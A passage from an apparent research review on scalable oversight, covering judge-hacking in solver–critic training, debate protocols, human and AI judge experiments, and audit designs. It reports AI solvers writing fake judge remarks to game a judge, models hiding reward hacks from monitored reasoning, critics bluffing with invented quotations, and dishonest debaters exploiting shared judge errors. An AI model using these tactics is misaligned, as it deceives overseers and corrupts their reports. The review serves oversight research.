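In the baseline, the solver began adding remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and skipped more of the mathematics. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and the judge accepted claims the solver hadn't justified.

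The judge's parameters never changed, so the solver's new style must have altered how the judge worked. In the lens model's terms, training may have reduced C as well as Re. An overseer who checks carefully at first may therefore check less as the explanations change, without deciding to.

With a critic present, the solver's solutions late in training did not show the same tricks, and the judge went through the solution and the objection step by step. Some of the critic's objections identified steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem and rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. Researchers had told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics learned to attack them anyway, because they were rewarded only for defeating the solver.

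In the effort model, a critic like this makes the cue harder to produce for wrong answers. Asserting an unjustified step takes little effort when only the judge will read it, but more when an opponent is rewarded for pointing it out. The behaviour fits this account, but Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the critic keeps the judge reliable.

Another experiment suggests why hacking is so easy without a critic. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the system's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at solving them. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A system may need to exploit only a few weaknesses to raise its score on every problem, which makes n large.

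Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Having it choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a faster decline. The researchers guess that the format interfered with the solver's mathematics. The result is still discouraging for the hope that explanations will stay trustworthy if their format makes them easier to check.

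Honest solving could still be the easiest way to get the reward. In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training overrode the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of solvers not given the instruction. The effort model predicts this result when quality takes little enough effort.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also trains against the judge, so it too can learn cues. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, while here longer objections made the judge reject it.

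Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this. At 150 words the critic used bold type and more emphatic language and occasionally dominated the exchange, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained this way will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

The limits have a drawback, because some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. Runs with the three limits reached similar peak accuracy, so the drawback was not obvious on these problems, where the critic can often point to one faulty line. It could matter much more when reviewing a long research report or a large program, where an objection may depend on several passages together.

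A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They attribute the difference to that experiment's limits on the model's reasoning and to its easier problems, which the model could mostly solve from the start.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for instance inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Even so, the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one, and longer still when the solver could reply. In that last setup, the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the stronger judge and a critic. Adding opponents therefore helped even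 when much of what they wrote was false, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the judge was following good arguments.

The judge sets another limit. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could often tell whether a solution was correct but had difficulty getting the judge to agree.

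These results come from mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. The judge was also not much weaker than the solver. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in subjective areas.

### Training on written reasoning

Overseers can also look for warning signs in a model's reasoning, such as a remark that it is about to exploit a flaw in the scoring. This seems a good cue because a model is unlikely to mention a shortcut it isn't taking. But if training penalises such remarks, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the second is usually easier.

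Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that Google analysed to estimate how training affects written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. If the 26% increase matches the rise in shortcuts, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts present at the start of the run.

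In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it much more likely that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the earlier run. The effort model also predicts this result, because a cue that doesn't affect the score attracts no effort. Developers can keep a warning sign informative by leaving it out of the reward, but then they can't use it to train the behaviour away.

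Hiding the reasoning from the scoring may not always be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks with exploitable scoring. When training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, the models learned to exploit the scoring while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have favoured that description because it was closer to what the original models would have written, even though no overseer had asked for it.

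## Do opposing arguments make overseers judge the reasons?

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the overseer. Two AI systems argue for opposing verdicts, and the overseer decides between them. The premise of debate is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater with a capable opponent should do best by defending the truth.

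*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent objects that one step misdescribes an outside library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which the overseer can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

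Debate removes one shortcut, because an overseer can't simply defer to the AI when the AIs disagree. But overseers can still pick the side that sounds better, and better verdicts alone don't prove that they weighed the reasons. For example, in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an opponent that often bluffed still kept a weakened AI judge reliable for longer.

### What the formal results guarantee

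Researchers have studied mathematically how little human judgement an overseer needs in a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks with a very large number of steps, some of which only a person can judge. One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, which involves deciding whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the overseer checks only that step. The opponent can point to a mistake if there is one, and otherwise any step it names will pass the check.

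Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements can stay fixed however long the task is. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Another version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a debater leaves out a caffeine study and estimates that three quarters of people would call the study flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. This version needs more judgements when small errors in the estimates could change the final result.

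These results require a debater to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, which may be impractical for a difficult claim. The debater can instead split the claim into a few subclaims, let the opponent dispute one, split that one, and continue until a person can settle what remains. But this lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of these claims is false. But there is no known efficient way to find the factors, so the honest opponent can't tell which claim to dispute.

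In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, but it gets the reward only if it named the direction of the error correctly. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover earns almost nothing by hiding flaws.

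An estimator can also defeat a sound argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments. In these arguments, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority changes only if about a quarter of the positive studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with 20 necessary steps has a ρ of 20, because the chance that at least one step fails can be 20 times the chance that any particular step does.

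Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument it can fully answer questions about can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. The estimator can hold a prover that is right on a share p of questions to about p/ρ^(d+1), without using much more computation than the prover. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed payoff for an honest prover is only 1/256, so training would have to pick up very small differences in reward. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

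Both results define the right answer in terms of human judgement on the small questions. They don't establish that people judge those questions well, and the 2023 paper leaves open what happens if people are wrong about some of them. Most experiments on debate also use a looser procedure, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a side.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate did better than consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where skilled human debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used AI debaters. The advantage shrank when judges could see the text, so some of it probably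 came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate had little benefit over asking the judge directly when the debaters had no extra information. It also traced 11 of the 12 wrong verdicts it examined on logic problems to the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

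### How people changed their minds after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Participants were told not to look anything up.

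In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had supported exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. Participants who had heard of Concorde could reject this reply. (A very careful reader might also have noticed that the ban dated from 1973, before the market it supposedly constrained. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.)

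In the main debate experiment, 41.3% of participants chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy experiment, one AI argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, true or false. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

Carro and colleagues balanced their sample so that about half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This complicates the result for debate, because these participants tended to choose the false statement at first, and a debate could have raised accuracy towards 50% just by leaving them unsure enough to guess. Most of the gain came from this group, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 participants, a final accuracy of 57.6% is also not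 clearly better than 50%.

Counting how many people changed their answers helps test this explanation. In the experiments in the last two rows of the table, people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone.

| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
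| Debate, main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

In the main experiment, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first changed their answer, compared with 4 of the 38 who were right. If the debate only made people guess, about half of the guessers would have kept their original answer by luck. Four people gave up a right answer, so about eight of the 38 would have been guessing. The same rate of guessing among the other 54 would have produced about six corrections, 13 fewer than the actual 19. A difference this large between the two groups' rates of changing answers would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

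The people in the last two rows are a cleaner test, because about half of them were right at the start and a return to 50% couldn't have raised their accuracy. Together, these 232 people went from 51.3% to 59.1%, with 39 corrections and 21 new mistakes. Neither experiment's result was significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but the combined difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.03 without that correction). Debate therefore probably helped people, but by closer to eight points than 16.

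Participants in the consultancy experiment seem to have deferred to the consultant. They changed their answers more often than in the main debate experiment, but they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Because the researchers assigned the consultant's positions, this form of consultancy is the easily beaten baseline that Recchia and colleagues warn about. Carro and colleagues didn't test people with open consultancy, in which the AI picks the answer it defends.

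In the remaining experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The gain wasn't statistically significant, and the uncertainty range for the final figure is 49% to 67%. If the gain is real, people learned something about the topic and didn't just pick the debater who sounded better.

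Rahman and colleagues had asked a similar question in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), with judges who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate did better than consultancy there too. People's accuracy rose less than in Carro's main experiment, but it also started higher, which fits the idea that a return towards 50% inflated Carro's result.

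Overseers may still have been reading cues instead of judging the reasons. Carro and others reported in 2025 that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for a position that matches their own beliefs, so the true side may just have sounded better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of 369 people, that presentation alone moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

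### Whether AI judges check the critic

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. On Carro's questions, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI rose from 85% to 90% accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the stronger models probably knew many of the facts.

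They also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the belief was true (from 91% to 93%) and less accurate when it was false (from 13% to 8%). It seems to have used the debate to support the belief it started with. However, they told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given sufficiently strong reasons, so some of this effect may reflect how the model handled conflicting instructions.

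*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) looks more closely at what judges do with an objection. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. It also shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking, according to a review of the transcripts.

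| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

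In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. They had become better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. The size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt, and with a simpler one the gain for the first pairing was only 7.3 points.

In the other two pairings, adding a critic made the judge check less. These judges summarised the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. An opposing argument meant to encourage checking can therefore reduce it, at least with weaker judges.

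It is harder to show that checking produced the gains in the first three pairings, because deferring to the critic could have produced the same pattern. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and with its help the judges came within three points of the critic's own score. A judge that copied the critic's verdicts would have matched that score. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, so copying would not have helped. The transcripts are the main evidence against deference. A more direct test would measure how often judges overrule a critic that is wrong.

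Longer arguments made no measurable difference. In the pairings that gained from debate, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals, so almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. A second consultant didn't have the same effect on the programming problems, which suggests that judges needed an independent objection and not just more text. The useful part of debate therefore looks much like the two-sided explanations that helped people judge exam answers. These results give little support to the idea that repeated questioning exposes false claims. However, one counterexample can settle whether a program works, and rebuttals might matter more for questions without such a clear test.

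### Predictable mistakes and juries

The formal guarantees are most likely to fail where people make systematic errors. AISI lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of such errors in the judgements developers use for training. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that these errors could allow dishonest debaters to win.

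Asking several people the same question mostly corrects random mistakes, but it doesn't correct systematic ones, and a debater can look for those. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the small questions that could decide a debate, and always the same 1%. If a dishonest debater can choose among 100 arguments, each resting on a different question, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one rests on a question people get wrong. The honest opponent may then point to the flawed step and still lose. The honest debater can also choose among arguments, but it can win with any sound one that avoids those questions, so the judge's mistakes mainly help the dishonest debater.

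The dishonest debater could discover those questions during training, by learning which arguments win.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries may reduce the risk. If three judges each get 1% of questions wrong, independently, the majority will be wrong on about 0.03%. If all three get the same questions wrong, the majority will be wrong on 1%, and adding more judges of the same kind won't help.

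AI judges seem closer to the second case. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The panel added so little because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Voting looks more promising for people. Carro and colleagues took existing answers from 216 participants and grouped them into 72 trios who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right for 43.1% of trios before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people, but it was only two trios better than the simple majority vote.

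Most of that rise came from the debate and the low starting point. The 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate were right 58.6% of the time afterwards. If three voters with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what simple voting achieved. This suggests that people's mistakes didn't overlap much, but 72 trios are too few to measure the overlap well.

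Discussing the debate did not add to the advantage of voting. People who talked it over with others were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after. For people who discussed it with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on the mix of models. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, though this could be chance. It rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that drew on five different models. In three-judge panels of identical models, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer. Forcing these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In mixed panels, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, but this reversal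 was statistically clear only with seven judges.

The mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the models. Carro and colleagues didn't try voting with mixed panels, and increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't help significantly. Their debaters also argued for assigned statements. That makes the test easier than the situation that worries Voudouris and colleagues, where a debater can choose claims that suit the jury's shared mistakes.

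## How to test for cue reliance and design oversight around it

If sound arguments also tend to be well written, an overseer who checks the reasoning and one who judges by the writing quality will reach much the same verdicts. To tell them apart, researchers have to test overseers on flawed arguments that are well written and sound arguments that are badly written.

### A two-by-two audit

An auditor takes questions with known answers and prepares four explanations for each. Two are sound, and two contain a flaw that leads to a wrong answer. One explanation in each pair is polished and the other is plain. Each overseer sees only one of the four. The acceptance rates might look like this:

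| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 90% | 70% |
| Flawed reasoning | 65% | 45% |

When all the sound answers are polished and all the flawed ones are plain, the overseer seems to separate them by 45 points (90% against 45%). The gap is 25 points when both kinds of answer have the same style, and 5 points (70% against 65%) when only the flawed answers are polished. The overseer judges in the same way in all three cases.

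For the cases in between, let r be the share of sound answers that are polished minus the share of flawed answers that are polished. The gap is then 25 + 20r points. The 25 comes from the reasoning, or from something else that differs between the sound and flawed versions, and the 20r comes from polish. An experiment that uses a system's ordinary answers measures only the sum. If training lowers r, the gap shrinks even if the overseer's habits stay the same.

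The audit needs few people. With 100 independent judgments in each cell, the margin of error on the 25-point gap is about 9 points. Reaching that precision would take slightly more than 40 people judging ten answers each, because judgments by the same person aren't fully independent. Preparing the texts is harder. Marusich and colleagues kept length and reading level similar across explanation styles, but their most persuasive version also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so persuasiveness alone may not explain its effects. Experts should confirm that the rewriting hasn't repaired a flaw or added one. The auditor can also include empty and mismatched explanations as controls, as Cai and colleagues did.

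Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) used a similar design with AI judges in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They took a model's reasoning about factual questions and inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. This made the text less fluent without changing the argument. In another version, they made the four statements false.

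When true statements were added at the start, the acceptance rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 91% to 61%. With false statements, it fell to 48%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 49% to 18% with true statements and to 23% with false ones. Adding the statements therefore affected both judges more than making them false did. But the false statements were irrelevant to the question, so we can't infer how well these judges would catch an error that the answer depends on.

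### Planted errors that the overseer must find

An overseer can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, such as disliking its tone. Asking the overseer to locate the error makes it much harder to be right by luck. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of giving the right verdict, but only a 10% chance of picking the faulty step in a ten-step solution.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for this kind of test. They cover medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language also used in Recchia's later experiments. For graduate-level science questions, experts revised flawed solutions so that a non-expert might believe them even after searching the internet. Each of these solutions has a clear first error. The errors in one of the medical datasets are mistakes GPT-4 made on hard exam questions.

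On those medical questions, a clinician accepted 92% of the right solutions and 56% of the wrong ones. The clinician rejected the other 44% of the wrong solutions but described the actual error in only about 34%. Some rejections were therefore probably based on a different objection, though the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions. AI models also differed in how well they could detect a flaw and how well they could name it. GPT-4o was about as good as two other leading models of its time at deciding whether a science solution was flawed, but much worse than they were at naming the flaw.

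Programmers were asked to find what was wrong with flawed arguments about whether a program worked. They found the problem that other experts had identified 60% of the time when the argument's conclusion was wrong, but only 26% of the time when it was right. People may look harder for a flaw when they already doubt the conclusion. Some of the difference could also come from ambiguity, because experts often disagreed about what was wrong with the arguments that reached the right conclusion.

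Recchia and colleagues acknowledge a limit of testing with planted errors, which may differ from the errors of a model that is trying to avoid detection. The location of an error can also be debatable. When the researchers gave an AI model both the correct and the flawed science solutions, it identified the same first error as the experts in only 74% of cases. A fair scoring scheme should therefore accept more than one description of the same mistake.

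Auditors can also leave the explanation alone and change the facts. If a written argument misstates a number in a chart, the auditor can edit the chart to make the argument true and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, show that a judge can fail this test either because it ignores the image or because it didn't detect the edit.

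They recommend adding a planted-error test on the unedited image, in which the judge should rate a correct argument above one that misdescribes the image. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision scored zero on the editing test but passed the planted-error test every time. An auditor who ran only the editing test would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't using the images. But averaged over four sets of questions, it passed the planted-error test only 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Similarly, if a human overseer's verdict stays the same after the auditor repairs a flaw, the overseer may not have noticed the repair.

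### Errors caught, and the score for accepting everything

The main experiments by Tu and colleagues show why an audit should report the share of errors caught separately from accuracy. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers to 500 grade-school mathematics problems and 500 factual questions.

| | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the judge saw only the answer | 75.2% | 58.2% |
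| Accuracy when it also saw the reasoning | 94.6% | 33.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, answer only | 40% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | 87% | 86% |
| Accuracy from accepting everything | 94.0% | 23.2% |

The reasoning made the judge accept nearly all the wrong answers in both sets. The judge's accuracy rose by 19 points on the mathematics set, where most answers were right, and fell by 25 points on the factual set, where most were wrong. On the mathematics set, it did only 0.6 points better than a judge that accepted every answer.

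Even d' can overstate how much seeing the reasoning helps a judge. On the mathematics, d' rose from about 1.0 to about 1.8 once the judge saw the reasoning, but the judge caught only four of the 30 wrong answers, down from 18. The rise in d' came mostly from the drop in right answers rejected, from 112 to one. Whether the judge is better overall depends on how much harm a missed error does.

The score an overseer would get by accepting every answer is the right comparison only if the system chooses its answers as it would in real use, as in open consultancy.

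### Links from claims to sources

A link to a source gives the overseer something to check that the model didn't write. Kim and colleagues found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. But people have to open the links to check an answer against them, and they rarely do. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates for any AI system tested. Satisfaction stayed high even with a system whose references were less accurate.

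Links can work as a cue even when nobody opens them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which sources made people more confident and seemed to make the AI's response more credible. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people checked citations in just under 10% of cases, and those who checked trusted the answers less. Some citations were random, and people who checked those trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73). This is reassuring about the people who checked, but a model can attach an irrelevant link to a false claim as easily as a relevant link to a true one.

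Putting evidence next to each claim might encourage people to read the evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an elaborate version of this with 26 researchers, who asked an AI about scientific papers and then edited text it had written. The interface split the answer and the papers into individual claims, linked each claim to evidence, and marked both unsupported claims and points the answer had left out. The researchers trusted the AI significantly less than they did with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its text. They liked the idea of the breakdown but found the screen cluttered, and they were short of time.

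Marking omissions could still help by exposing answers that mislead with true statements. Links also have a limit that better design won't fix, because an argument's conclusion may not follow from its facts even when every fact has a good source.

### The overseer's own answer first

Overseers who commit to an answer before they see the AI's have something to compare it with. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier experiments found committing first can reduce over-reliance. It also records what the overseer knew beforehand, so an auditor can separate errors the overseer caught from questions they could already answer.

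In one visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time at first, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 2 would have had about a 25% chance at a confidence of 4.

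Answering before seeing the AI's answer protects correct first answers, but also confident mistakes. Participants had read that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time, yet their final accuracy was around 49%. No group saw the AI's answer first, so we don't know whether answering first made participants more stubborn or whether they would have resisted the advice anyway. The procedure also takes more time and helps little when the overseer's first answer is a guess.

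### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can gather evidence for overseers without telling them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best test of this, in which people judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

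Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a person working alone and 80.6% for a group vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the group vote was more accurate (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the group vote for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Only showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved their individual accuracy, which was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% without help. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable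 harm. If we treat agreeing with the hidden verdict as accepting it, d' was about 1.2 with the evidence and about 0.9 without it.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 84% to 86% accuracy when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two full arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt.

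When several raters with evidence voted on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The AI fact-checker had made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences where it was fairly confident, so no person reviewed them. These account for roughly three quarters of the mistakes that remained after the vote. Sending people only the doubtful cases works as long as the AI's confidence is informative, but training could weaken that cue too.

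In a later round, the evidence no longer improved the raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences. The same pool of raters had become better at the task and were right 82.7% of the time without help. The version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them significantly less accurate. Even an assistant that shows only evidence chooses which evidence to show. This one hadn't been trained to win the raters' approval, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a one-sided selection.

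### Uniform style and length

If every explanation has the same format, length and tone, overseers can't use those features to choose between answers. In the two-by-two audit, uniform style sets r to zero and fixes the gap at 25 points. This is worth doing if training might push r below zero. But if polish already goes with soundness, with r at 0.5 for example, uniform style shrinks the gap from 35 points to 25. Rewriting explanations in a uniform style can also remove honest signs of doubt, which people use well when those signs are informative.

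A uniform style doesn't enable overseers to check work they couldn't otherwise check. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested AI judges on real students' mathematics and examined 72 solutions to which a judge had given badly wrong scores. When these solutions were rewritten in a standard format that kept their logic, 64 of the scores were still badly wrong. The judge apparently struggled mainly with the students' reasoning rather than their untidy presentation.

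Word limits are the simplest form of this control, and in experiments by Kenton and colleagues they stopped a critic from winning by writing more. But some arguments need more space than a limit allows. Rewriting the answer avoids that problem, though whoever rewrites it has to leave its errors in place. A helpful AI editor might correct a false step without saying so, and the overseer would then approve an argument that the original system never made.

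### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

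The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover, in a "helpful" role, earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The same prover, in a "sneaky" role, earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it.
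4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round.

The sneaky role keeps producing wrong answers that have whatever features the verifier currently relies on. Those features then no longer help it tell right answers from wrong ones, so the verifier has to learn better ones. This is close to running the two-by-two audit repeatedly and training on the hardest cell.

Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although they had played no part in the process. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the original model's, and many more of the helpful solutions were correct. In a pilot study that the researchers consider possibly flawed, people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. If both results are right, some of the features that mislead a small model also mislead people.

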